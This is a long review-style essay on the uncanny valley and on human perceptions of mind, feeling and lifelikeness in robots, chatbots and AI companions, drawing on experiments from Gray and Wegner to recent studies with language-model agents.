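*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large overall effect, with a Hedges' g of 1.01. Hedges' g is a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of this size means that about 84% of ratings of the comparison figure are better than the average rating of the uncanny one. Small studies tended to report bigger effects,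 which suggests that journals had published striking results and left out others. Without the 66 least precise results, the overall effect fell to 0.68, which is still substantial.

The two meta-analyses differed in scope. Diel and colleagues included only experiments designed to test the uncanny valley, many of which used pictures made for the experiment. Some experimenters moved or stretched the features of a face until it no longer looked real, which produced the largest effects, averaging 1.46. Others blended a photograph of a person with a picture of a robot, or gave a human face a synthetic voice. These experiments show convincingly that a slightly wrong human face or voice disturbs people, but they are less informative about whether robots become less appealing as engineers make them more humanlike. In experiments that compared existing robots, characters and people, the effect averaged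 1.20. Only three of those studies used standardised pictures, and their average effect was 0.82, with a margin of error that included zero.

The size of the effect also depends on which side of the valley an experiment measures. The effect was 1.34 when researchers compared the uncanny figure with a more humanlike one, usually a real person, and 0.64 when they compared it with a more mechanical one. The larger effect partly reflects an unsurprising preference for real people over flawed copies. A designer deciding whether to add realism needs the smaller effect, because it shows how much worse people react to a near-human figure than to a plainer machine.

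In a doctoral dissertation, Ratajczyk analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments and found that they became more negative as artificial agents became more humanlike. Facial features had a more complicated relation to eeriness. The comments don't follow the rising curve that Mara and colleagues found, but both results could be right, because people who comment on a video of an android are quite different from students who have agreed to spend ten minutes with a NAO.

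The pooled studies leave it unclear whether uncanny figures look more alive or less alive than others. Five of the effects that Diel and colleagues collected used ratings of "alive" and averaged 1.19. A sixth went strongly in the opposite direction, and including it cut the average to 0.55, which was no longer statistically significant.

### Machines that seem to feel

Many explanations of the uncanny valley concern appearance, but *Feeling robots and human zombies*, by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, proposes that a humanlike robot is unnerving because it looks as though it can feel. People expect machines to act and even to plan, but not to have feelings, so a face that suggests pain or fear violates that expectation.

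In the first of three experiments, people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and the rest saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts in view. Both groups then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and how capable they thought the robot was of feeling pain and fear, planning actions and controlling itself.

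The second experiment used a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray instead of a robot. Each of 45 people read that it was just very powerful, that it could plan ahead and control itself, or that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In the third, each of 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he couldn't plan or make goals, or that he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear.

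| What people saw or read about | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 |
| Powerful computer | 1.22 |
| Computer that can plan | 1.36 |
| Computer that can feel | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

Kaspar's face made it seem more able to feel (1.71, compared with 1.30 from behind) but no more able to plan. People who thought the robot could feel were also more uneasy, but perceived feeling can explain only part of the face's effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, each extra point of perceived feeling went with about 0.4 points of unease. The face raised perceived feeling by 0.41 points, which would account for about 0.16 of the 0.45-point difference in unease, or roughly a third. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching, and unease was low even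 among those who saw the face.

The computer described as able to feel caused more unease than the one described as able to plan, by nearly four standard deviations. The description of feeling was more persuasive, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. That description raised perceived feeling by 3.5 points and unease by 2.05, or 0.59 points of unease per point of feeling. The description of planning raised perceived planning and self-control by 2.14 points and unease by 0.14, or 0.07 per point. An effect this large is still reason for suspicion. Participants had just read that a supercomputer gets hungry and afraid when they were asked whether they felt creeped out. They were reacting to a startling idea, and a user who gradually comes to suspect that a machine has feelings may react differently.

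Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, summarise the later studies that support this account. In *The uncanny of mind in a machine* (2020), Markus Appel and colleagues reported four experiments with written descriptions of robots. Robots that could feel seemed eeriest to people, followed by robots that could think and plan, and then robots that were mere tools, although the robot's context changed the result. The ranking suggests that intelligence can be slightly eerie too. Gray and Wegner had found no significant difference in eeriness between the powerful computer and the one that could plan, but with about 15 people in each group they would probably have missed a modest one.

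In 2017 Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler tested the same idea with a virtual reality scene in which the characters showed empathy. Some participants believed that people were controlling the characters, and others that the characters were autonomous AI systems. Participants found the characters eerier when they believed a computer was producing the emotions, even though they rated them as equally humanlike and attractive in both cases. Since only the explanation differed, the characters' looks can't have caused the difference. But apparent feeling may not have been the only cause, because a program that can hold an empathetic conversation unaided is also remarkably intelligent, and the experiment could not separate the two impressions. Jang and colleagues also cite work in which removing humanlike robots' apparent capacity for feelings made them less uncanny, and studies of chatbots and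 smart speakers that reproduced the effect of describing a machine as having feelings.

### The case against perceived feeling

Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016), in *Now you feel it, now you don’t*, report that people who saw more feeling in a robot found it less eerie, the opposite of what we would expect if seeming to feel made robots eerie. In an online study, 155 people looked at forty pictures of the same type of robot with a human partner. In some pictures it was giving directions, and in others it was hugging the person or giving money to a beggar. Participants rated the robot in each picture on seven-point scales, including reassuring/eerie, intelligent/unintelligent, animate/inanimate and able/unable to have emotions.

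Robots seemed less eerie when they seemed more intelligent, and slightly less eerie when they seemed more able to have emotions. A robot rated three points higher on ability to have emotions was only about 0.2 points less eerie. This link with emotion disappeared when the researchers added ratings of animacy and human likeness to the analysis. Intelligence, animacy and human likeness each predicted less eeriness, and animacy predicted it about as well as intelligence did. This is unusually direct evidence on how seeming smart and seeming alive relate to eeriness, because the same analysis included both judgments.

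A general liking for the robot could explain all these links, because "reassuring" is a compliment. The researchers improved on this in a laboratory study in Abu Dhabi, where 106 people rated eeriness on its own scale. A sign above the screen defined it as a "strange and slightly frightening feeling". This time perceived emotion had no effect on how eerie robots seemed. Robots that seemed more intelligent were still less eerie, and robots that seemed less useful were eerier. The participants also judged pictures of two people together, and found people eerier when they seemed less capable of emotion, which agrees with the experiment about the man who couldn't feel.

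One result of the online study fits poorly with the idea that violated expectations make a machine eerie. People found the robot less believable when it seemed more emotional, so its emotions apparently conflicted with what they expected of a robot. Yet they liked it more and found it no eerier.

Another mismatch appears in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, where people rated how creepy several robots and a human were and how much mind they seemed to have. The second creepiest robot was rated creepier than two others, although all three scored about the same for mind.

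The most thorough criticism is a 2024 meta-regression by Karl MacDorman, a co-author of the larger meta-analysis. A meta-regression relates the size of the effect in each study to features of the study. According to Jang and colleagues, it found that a robot's physical appearance often influenced eeriness more than the feelings researchers attributed to it. Written descriptions of feeling made almost no difference when people could also see the robot. In an accompanying experiment, MacDorman compared people who had looked at the same robots. Those who ascribed more sentience to the robots did not find them eerier.

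Appearance can also disturb people when unexpected feeling is an unlikely explanation. The 18 effects for animals in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues averaged 1.94, higher than the overall effect. People already believe that cats can feel, so the suggestion of feeling can't be what makes a distorted picture of a cat eerie. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested the predictions of nine kinds of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of image for eeriness and coldness. The results supported an explanation based on configural processing, which means seeing a face as an arrangement instead of a set of parts. People are very sensitive to small errors in the spacing of familiar features, so an eye slightly too high looks wrong at once. Gray and Wegner accept that the uncanny valley has several causes, and mention that monkeys show it too.

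There is good evidence that people dislike the idea of a machine with feelings, at least when they only read about the machine. The claim that humanlike robots look eerie because they seem to feel is not well supported, since it rests mainly on twelve seconds of Kaspar, whose face had other effects that the experiment did not measure. The results also suggest that if a description of feelings loses its effect once people see a body, it should have the most effect for a machine without one, such as a chatbot. MacDorman also expects mind perception to remain important for AI that has no body.

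### An AI counsellor that talks about its pain

Stein and MacDorman describe an "uncanny valley of mind", an aversion to machines that behave, think or feel in too humanlike a way. They trace it partly to a threat to human distinctiveness, since many people believe that reasoning, emotion and creativity make our species special. Ratajczyk also found that beliefs about human uniqueness affected how eerie people found humanlike agents. On this account, a chatbot could be unsettling because it is brilliant, whether or not it seems to feel anything. That is hard to reconcile with the low ratings of unease for the computer that could plan. However, computers that plan were already familiar in 2012, and a machine that writes moving poetry may seem a greater threat.

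In their own experiment, Jang and colleagues varied how much Cure, an AI counsellor, talked about its inner life. They analysed responses from 193 Korean students, each of whom had a short text conversation with Cure about academic stress, relationships and managing time. The researchers had written all of Cure's messages in advance, and the students replied by pressing buttons. The messages appeared next to either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless robotic device.

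Cure presented the same material in one of three ways. Without self-disclosure, it gave the information as plain fact. With low self-disclosure, it recounted a painful experience that someone had told it about during its counselling work. With high self-disclosure, it claimed to have lived through the experience and described its own hurt. In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions, and Cure seemed more capable of feeling to them the more it disclosed.

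| Average rating (1 to 7) | No disclosure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, robotic image | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Intimacy, photograph | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Human likeness, robotic image | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.26 |
| Human likeness, photograph | 2.65 | 3.28 | 3.34 |

Students felt closer to Cure the more it disclosed when it had the photograph, but with the robotic image, closeness rose when Cure told someone else's story and fell again when it presented the pain as its own. Human likeness, which students rated on word pairs that included artificial/lifelike and unconscious/conscious, also peaked with the robotic image when Cure told someone else's story. On this measure, however, the difference between the two images narrowly missed significance and was clearly not significant after correction for multiple tests.

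Trust ratings, which covered Cure's skill and competence as a counsellor, also depended on its appearance. With the photograph, they rose from 3.19 without disclosure to 4.26 with high disclosure. With the robotic image, high disclosure got the lowest rating (3.60), but no two of the three versions differed significantly. Talking about its own pain made the human-looking Cure seem better at its job, even though all versions gave students equivalent information about their problems.

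The researchers compare the results for the robotic image to the uncanny valley, but this is premature because they did not measure eeriness. Students may have felt less close to a faceless device that described its own suffering because they thought it was lying, a sensible reaction that need not involve eeriness. The students did not find its remarks more inappropriate than those of the other versions, but they could have thought the remarks untrue without thinking them improper. The peak also depends on one group of 31 students, left after the researchers removed 21 people because their responses arrived in a burst and differed systematically from the rest. The experiment had no version without a picture, although many people use chatbots without one.

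### Flat and eerie

A machine that doesn't seem alive need not be eerie. The eeriness scale in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues consists of word pairs such as dull/freaky, plain/weird, bland/uncanny and unemotional/hair-raising. A text chatbot that explains tax forms would probably score low on all of them, because users see no sign of life in it and aren't troubled by the absence. A video avatar with realistic skin and lips that move slightly out of time with its voice might seem more alive than the chatbot and also much eerier.

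People rated the capacity for feeling of Gray and Wegner's planning computer at 1.03, practically the minimum. They thought the computer was capable but had no feelings, and it hardly bothered them.

Dislike is different from both flatness and eeriness. Diel and colleagues note that something could get a low rating for likeability or pleasantness without being uncanny, and that the reverse also happens. Their example is the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* (2004). A viewer may feel warmly towards him and still find him uncanny because of how he is animated. A companion agent with poor likeability scores could therefore be creepy, rude or merely boring, and its makers couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

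People seem to find a lack of feeling eerier in a human being than in a computer. A computer that could plan but not feel scored 1.36 for unease, while a man who could not feel, but whom people still thought fairly capable of planning, scored 2.88. The scores come from different participants in different experiments, but the gap is large. People expect human beings to have feelings and computers to have none.

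This raises the possibility that a very humanlike robot disturbs people because, like the man, it looks like a person yet seems to feel nothing. That would be nearly the opposite of the original explanation. Kaspar's average score for feeling was only 1.71 out of 5 even when people could see its face, so most can't have thought it felt much. But the people most uneasy about Kaspar tended to be those who thought it could feel more, which counts against this idea. Kaspar is still recognisably a robot, though, and an android that people at first took for a human would be a fairer test.

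## Experiments with conversational agents

A large language model can supply the conversation for a car, a robot or a companion app, so researchers can keep a system's skill at talking roughly the same while changing its body, its manner or what people believe about it. They can also add a language model to a system that had none and see which judgments change. The simple prediction is that adding the model will make the system seem much smarter but hardly more alive.

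### A talking car

*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in a driving experiment. Forty drivers each made three trips of about 15 minutes in a motion simulator, in an order that varied between drivers. One trip had no agent, one had a scripted agent and one had CARA, an agent that used ChatGPT. Every trip included four alarming events, such as a dog running into the road or a car honking aggressively from behind. After each event, a hidden operator played the same sympathetic lines in the same voice for both agents. The agents differed in that drivers could also start a conversation with CARA at any time by saying "Hey, CARA". Both agents were voices with no face or body.

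| Average rating | Scripted agent | CARA | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy (Godspeed) | 2.62 | 3.07 | 0.023 |
| Perceived intelligence (Godspeed) | 3.51 | 3.79 | not significant |
| Likeability (Godspeed) | 3.75 | 3.97 | not significant |
| Competence (RoSAS) | 4.29 | 5.03 | 0.010 |
| Warmth (RoSAS) | 3.67 | 4.17 | not significant |

CARA, which uses a language model, averaged 0.72 points higher for intelligence than for animacy. The scripted agent had a larger gap, 0.89 points. Adding the language model narrowed the gap, and animacy was the only Godspeed rating that rose significantly. So an agent can still be rated higher for intelligence than for animacy even when its language model has raised lifelikeness more than perceived intelligence.

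However, the results don't establish a separate effect. Going by the published standard errors, the rise was about 0.44 standard deviations for animacy and 0.32 for perceived intelligence, and the researchers did not test whether these differed. The animacy result would also no longer be significant after correcting for the five Godspeed scales tested. And drivers did rate CARA as more competent on RoSAS.

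The two items that count towards animacy on Godspeed but towards competence on RoSAS, "interactive" and "responsive", may explain this pattern. An agent that answers questions is more interactive than one that only makes announcements. If drivers had rated CARA 1.35 points higher on each of those two items and no higher on the other four, its animacy average would have risen by 0.45, the difference in the table, even though they found it only more responsive and no more alive. Ratings for the individual items would show whether this happened, but Bond and colleagues report only averages.

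CARA may also have had little chance to seem intelligent. Drivers asked it why the car behind was honking and what the speed limit was, but ChatGPT ran on a tablet behind the driver's seat and apparently couldn't see the simulated road. The scripted agent didn't have to answer questions, so it couldn't give wrong answers.

The drivers' remarks suggest that they thought of CARA in different ways. Some tested it with questions such as "what's 2 plus 2?", and most wanted information or help with driving. A few asked whether it enjoyed its job or ever wished it could leave the car. The researchers counted 18 such personal remarks among 251, and some of the 18 were probably jokes or habitual small talk.

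### A robot with a memory

In *ARIS*, Datta, Ke and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a Pepper robot that used the same language model, Grok 2. Both could hold a conversation, whereas only one of the agents in the driving experiment could. The plain version listened and replied. The enhanced version, ARIS, could also recognise faces, store facts about people and their relationships, look up earlier remarks, comment on what its camera saw, and perform movements such as high-fives and dances.

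Twenty-four people took part in pairs, and the analysis included 23 of them. One person chatted with the robot and described their partner, including the partner's name and hobbies. Then the partner had a turn. Each pair met both versions, and the order varied between pairs.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Plain version | ARIS | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 3.20 | 4.00 | 0.70 |
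| Perceived intelligence | 3.35 | 4.15 | 0.74 |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.65 | 3.98 | 1.05 |
| Likeability | 3.93 | 4.35 | 0.46 |

Animacy and perceived intelligence both rose by 0.80 points, so the gap between them was 0.15 points for both versions. The gap can evidently be small for a robot with a language model. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 0.95 points when four members of a laboratory talked to a NAO robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but four people are too few to show why the gaps differ.

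Different features of ARIS could have caused the equal rises in the two ratings, so the result is not strong evidence that the ratings go together. Perhaps the robot's memory and its remarks about people's clothes made it seem more intelligent, and its gestures made it seem more alive. If so, people would have used separate cues for each rating, and the ratings would have risen together only because the researchers added all the cues at once.

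Participants rated their engagement with the robot's movements at 3.91 for ARIS and 2.0 for the plain version. Datta and colleagues suggest that movement strongly influenced perceived animacy and anthropomorphism, and they attribute part of the gain in perceived intelligence to the robot's vision. They say they would need an ablation study, which removes one component at a time, to confirm these explanations.

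Participants may also have known which version was supposed to be better. The researchers excluded one man because he had selected "Agentic AI based" as the system on both of his forms, so the forms seem to have named the systems. Someone who had just selected that label might expect a more impressive robot.

### Memory, delay and voice

ARIS's memory system recognised only seven of the twelve people who went second, and it often failed because it had misheard a name. Nine of the twelve said that ARIS knew about their partner. Four said the same of the plain version, which had no system for recognising people or recording their relationships. Some people apparently see signs of memory in any robot that talks fluently about them.

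Memory can also slow a robot down. In a simulation, the researchers copied stored conversations until the robot had thousands of messages in memory. Replies took more than ten seconds once the robot was sending its language model a full history of 14,000 messages, but less than four seconds when it retrieved at most 80 relevant or recent ones. Nobody rated these delays, but if promptness is a cue to life, a companion agent that remembers everything could seem more knowledgeable and less alive because it answers slowly.

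An experiment could separate these influences by giving people the same replies at different speeds and independently varying whether the replies mention earlier conversations. Bond and colleagues controlled for other features by giving both of their agents the same voice and having them speak up unprompted after the same events, so neither voice nor that kind of initiative can explain why CARA seemed more alive. To study voice, researchers would keep the words and their timing the same and change only the voice.

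### A rude art teacher

A language model can also change a robot's manner without changing how well the robot does its job. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), Becker, Ahrens and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to give a humanoid robot either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality. The robot played an art teacher in a game of Quickdraw. In each of twelve rounds, a participant had 30 seconds to draw an object while the robot commented and tried to guess what it was. A separate neural network supplied the guesses, so both versions played about equally well. On average, the agreeable robot guessed 6.6 drawings correctly and the disagreeable one 6.4.

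Among the 63 participants, those who met the agreeable robot rated it much higher for likeability (3.80 versus 2.48) and somewhat higher for perceived safety. The researchers report no significant differences in animacy or perceived intelligence.

This result helps test the suspicion that Godspeed ratings mostly reflect how much people like a robot. The difference in likeability was about 1.4 standard deviations. If liking alone explained the correlations that Ho and MacDorman found, the rude robot should have scored roughly one standard deviation lower on both animacy and perceived intelligence. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected that difference.

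However, the researchers gave the robots different gestures to match their personalities. The agreeable robot raised its arms and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly, while the disagreeable one covered its face and looked angry when it guessed wrong. These angry gestures were unpleasant but quite lively, so they may have offset any perceived animacy the disagreeable robot lost by being disliked.

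Rudeness did affect perceived intelligence when people only read a conversation. Before the main experiment, 66 people each read one of two dialogues in which a chatbot correctly guessed the word a person was thinking of. In one of them, the chatbot made snide comments and showed little interest. Readers found the agreeable chatbot more intelligent (p = 0.03) and more empathetic. Becker and colleagues suggest that the rude chatbot seemed not to understand the aim of the game. People who played twelve rounds with the robot had much better evidence of its ability, which may be why its manners mattered less to them.

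### Passing for human

In all these experiments, people knew they were dealing with a machine, but in a Turing test the judge has to work out which conversation partner is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then decide which partner was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the AI system as the person half the time.

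| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to adopt the same persona | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The bottom two rows show that general ability may have little effect on whether judges take a system for a human. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, matches patterns in what the user types and has no knowledge of any subject. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, yet judges took it for a human no more often than ELIZA. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-3.5, which passed in 20% of games in a public online test, compared with 22% for ELIZA.

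Instructions to adopt a persona change how a model writes without giving it new abilities. With such instructions, GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, more often than the real people it was competing with. GPT-4o, without them, was judged human 21% of the time, but the persona may not explain the whole difference because GPT-4.5 is also a newer model. Isolating the persona's effect would require testing the same model with different instructions. The 2023 test came closer to this by using GPT-4 with different prompts, the most successful of which passed in 49.7% of games.

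In the 2023 test, 35% of the judges' reasons concerned linguistic style and 27% concerned social and emotional traits, which also suggests that the judges were not mainly looking for intelligence. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later test in which each judge talked to a single partner. It similarly concludes that style and emotional manner played a larger part in passing than intelligence as people traditionally understand it. Judges may take very wide knowledge and flawless typing as signs of a machine.

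Passing for human is different from seeming alive. Judges infer whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and that inference may have little to do with how lively the conversation feels. In the 2024 test, judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real people were human only 67% of the time. It would be odd to conclude that the people mistaken for machines lacked lifelikeness. In the 2025 test, judges had to choose which of two partners was human, so a system could win because the human happened to be dull.

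The Turing test could still help researchers test the idea that knowing what a machine is limits how alive it can seem. Someone who believes they are chatting with a person presumably also believes their partner is alive. If researchers then revealed that the partner was GPT-4.5 and asked for an animacy rating, they could see how much of that impression survived. A large drop would support the idea. Little or no change would suggest that the way GPT-4.5 conversed had created an impression of life that didn't depend on the mistaken belief.

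### Machines, tools and companions

Researchers can also change what people believe about a language model without letting them talk to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 470 American adults without expertise in computing watched one of three short videos or no video. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data.

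All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive and emotional capacities by the same amount, 0.53 points, even though the models' abilities had not changed. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions about the others.

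The physiological ratings, which are closest to lifelikeness, did not change. This fits the idea that people regard a language model as the wrong kind of thing to be alive, however friendly its description. But these ratings were already about as low as the scale allows, and a video about conversation gives viewers no reason to think a language model gets tired.

A follow-up experiment nine months later, with 604 people, found the same effect on ratings of ten cognitive and emotional capacities. Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. Some participants rated language models before this task and others after it.

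After the task, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.83 to 5.41 among those who had watched the companion video and from 5.33 to 4.79 in the tool group. The emotional ratings did not fall significantly. This resembles a separate effect, in which bad answers made language models seem less able to think but no less able to feel. The idea of separate cues predicts this pattern.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. When the researchers combined all four groups, the fall in cognitive ratings was not significant either (p = 0.17). Emotional ratings averaged only about 2.2, so they had little room to fall. The researchers also did not test whether cognitive ratings fell more than emotional ones. A stronger experiment would also show people unusually good answers, since emotional ratings have plenty of room to rise.

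Overall cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 in the original experiment to 5.22 in the follow-up, although language models had improved in the meantime. Emotional ratings barely changed. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. They had also screened the second sample by how often people used language models, not by how much they said they knew about AI, as in the first.

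### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

The companion video presented several attractive qualities at once. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two of them, autonomy and sentience, in four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations, solves problems and finds information. Its job was the same in every version, but its levels of autonomy and sentience varied.

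The autonomous Corion could turn itself on. When a breeze cooled the room, it decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the same breeze and stayed contented long afterwards. Participants then rated Corion's capacity for self-direction and its capacity to sense and feel, each from 0 to 100.

| What the description added | Rise in perceived autonomy | Rise in perceived sentience |
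|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (254 people) | 63.2 | 29.8 |
| Sentience (256 people) | 37.1 | 62.9 |

Each description had its largest effect on the quality it mentioned, but also affected the other considerably. People who read that Corion set its own goals inferred that it could feel to some extent, though the description did not mention feelings. The inference from sentience to autonomy was somewhat stronger. The difference between 37.1 and 29.8 could be due to chance, but the same imbalance appeared in two larger experiments.

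Those larger experiments varied both qualities at once, so every participant read whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The spillover was much smaller. Describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by a little over 0.4 standard deviations, down from 1.64, and describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 0.25, down from 1.30. Most of the spillover in the earlier experiments therefore seems to have come from people inferring the quality that the description left out. When told about both, they could imagine an assistant that had one without the other.

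Real companion agents rarely come with descriptions as complete as Corion's. In the story, Corion did act on its own initiative, and readers went on to suspect that it had feelings. A user who receives an unprompted message from a real chatbot might make the same inference, but they may instead assume that a company scheduled the message to bring them back.

Pauketat and colleagues did not ask about intelligence or lifelikeness, which are not quite the same as autonomy or sentience. A pilot study suggests why these concepts may be hard to separate. When 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with sentience, their idea of it included free will, humanlike intelligence and life, along with emotions and self-awareness. Someone who accepts that a machine is sentient may therefore also be attributing some of these other qualities to it.

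Autonomy also made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. This differs from Gray and Wegner's finding that a computer with feelings made people more uneasy than one that could plan. But unease and perceived harm are different measures, since someone can find a machine creepy without expecting it to harm anyone.

### Fifteen minutes with Jackie

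In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) combined a description with a conversation. They recruited 46 people at community fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum. Most used language models every week, but only two regularly talked to an AI companion.

Each participant first answered questions about AI in general, then read a description of an AI companion called Jackie. Half read that Jackie thinks, reflects and has a warm personality based on a deep mind and emotions. The rest read that it computes its answers from a database and simulates social behaviour without a mind or emotions. Everyone then chatted with the same Jackie for 15 minutes in the app Replika, on any subject they liked. Some asked it whether it had a mind or considered itself alive.

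| Average rating (1 to 7) | AI in general, before | Jackie, after |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (such as thinking and planning) | 4.24 | 3.92 |
| Experience (such as pleasure and pain) | 2.31 | 2.29 |

After the conversation, participants still rated Jackie much higher on thinking than on feeling. The gap of 1.63 points has the usual weaknesses of a level gap, but the low rating for feeling is informative. Even after 15 minutes with a product designed to be a companion, participants rated it almost the same on feeling as they had rated AI in general.

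The questions before the conversation were about AI and those after it were about Jackie, so the two columns don't measure whether people changed their minds. The published figures for change are also puzzling. Banks and Li report that agency ratings rose by an average of 0.52 points among people who had read the description that included a mind and by 0.22 points among the others, yet the overall average fell by 0.32. The change scores appear to cover only 36 people, because the researchers discarded blocks of answers in which someone had failed an attention check. Both sets of figures can be right only if the remaining people rated Jackie's agency extremely low. The experiment therefore can't show whether talking to Jackie made it seem more or less able to think.

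It is also doubtful whether the descriptions worked. The researchers' planned check was to look in participants' written impressions for signs that they attributed a mind to the AI, and it showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.75). At the end, participants chose the phrase that best described the AI. Of the 23 who had read that Jackie had a mind, 12 chose a description of a warm, empathetic entity, alone or together with a description of a program. About nine would have done so if the two groups had answered alike, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.07).

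Banks and Li mainly wanted to know whether seeing a mind in Jackie made it seem a more promising companion. They measured two kinds of promise. Self-improvement was the sense that Jackie could inspire people, fulfil them and make them better. Connection was the sense of being in step with Jackie and of caring for each other. Self-improvement averaged 3.29 and connection 2.55, both below the middle of the scale.

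Describing the agent as having a mind raised ratings for connection (p = 0.04) but not for self-improvement. The size of the effect is unclear. The researchers report a difference of 0.42 points between the groups, but their table gives an average of 2.55 for both the group that read the mindless description and the whole sample. With 23 people in each group, that would mean the two groups had the same average.

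People who already thought AI more capable of agency tended to see more potential for self-improvement in Jackie, while those who thought it more capable of feeling tended to expect more connection. Banks and Li infer that people can reach companionship by seeing the agent as a useful resource or by seeing it as something that feels. If they are right, some users could value a companion agent because it seems intelligent, even if it never seems to feel anything.

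This pattern comes from only 38 people. Ratings of the two kinds of companionship also correlated at 0.78, so most people who saw potential for one saw potential for the other. The analysis concerns the small part of each rating that the other does not predict. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or test whether belief in agency was more closely related to self-improvement than to connection. The two routes are best treated as a hypothesis for a larger experiment.

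Loneliness made almost no difference to either link, although lonely people might be expected to make more of any sign that Jackie had a mind. The link between agency and self-improvement was somewhat stronger among people who found their lives meaningful, but this difference, the largest of eight such comparisons, was not significant (p = 0.12). All the participants tried Jackie because a researcher had stopped them in a public place. People who install a companion app because they are lonely, and use it for months, may respond differently.

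## People living with robot pets and companion chatbots

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. People who live with a robot or talk to a chatbot for months learn how it behaves and what it can't do, which could make it seem either more or less alive. Researchers studying this long-term use can rarely change the machine, and much of their evidence comes from people who chose to write publicly about their experiences.

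### Robot dogs

Sony's robotic dog AIBO might seem alive without seeming clever. It walked after a pink ball and kicked it, offered its paw, showed moods with lights and learned new behaviour from the way people treated it. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) summarise four earlier studies of AIBO, one of which analysed more than 3,000 postings in online forums for AIBO owners. Among the members, 75% described AIBO as a technology, 60% credited it with mental states and 48% called it lifelike, so at least 23% described it as both a technology and lifelike.

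One AIBO owner was fascinated by the technology at first but came to care about the robot "as a pal". But owners who grew bored presumably stopped posting, so a forum will make lasting affection look more common than it is. The figures also don't cover intelligence, so they can't show whether AIBO seemed more alive than clever.

Gail Melson and colleagues had 72 children, aged 7 to 15, play with both the robot dog AIBO and a live dog. According to The Psychologist, the children clearly saw the live dog as more real and more alive, and they prodded AIBO and picked it up as if it were an object. Yet 76% gave answers that the researchers counted as granting AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the live dog.

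The children's answers to the moral questions are hard to interpret. Two of the five questions asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a child might say no because AIBO cost about $1,500. In the owners' forums, only 12% of postings attributed moral standing to AIBO. Much of the difference could be because the children were asked directly, whereas owners mentioned the subject only if it occurred to them.

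*Robotic pets in the lives of preschool children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2006) gives another reason for caution. It compared 80 preschoolers' responses to AIBO and a stuffed dog, and found that the children reasoned about the two in similar ways. About two thirds credited AIBO with mental states, and nearly as many said the same of the stuffed dog. Only about a quarter judged AIBO to be alive, compared with a fifth for the stuffed dog. Some children were probably playing pretend when they answered, and in pretend play any toy can be happy or hungry. Their behaviour towards the two differed more than their answers did. They were more often wary of AIBO and more often tried to get it to respond, whereas they moved the stuffed dog themselves.

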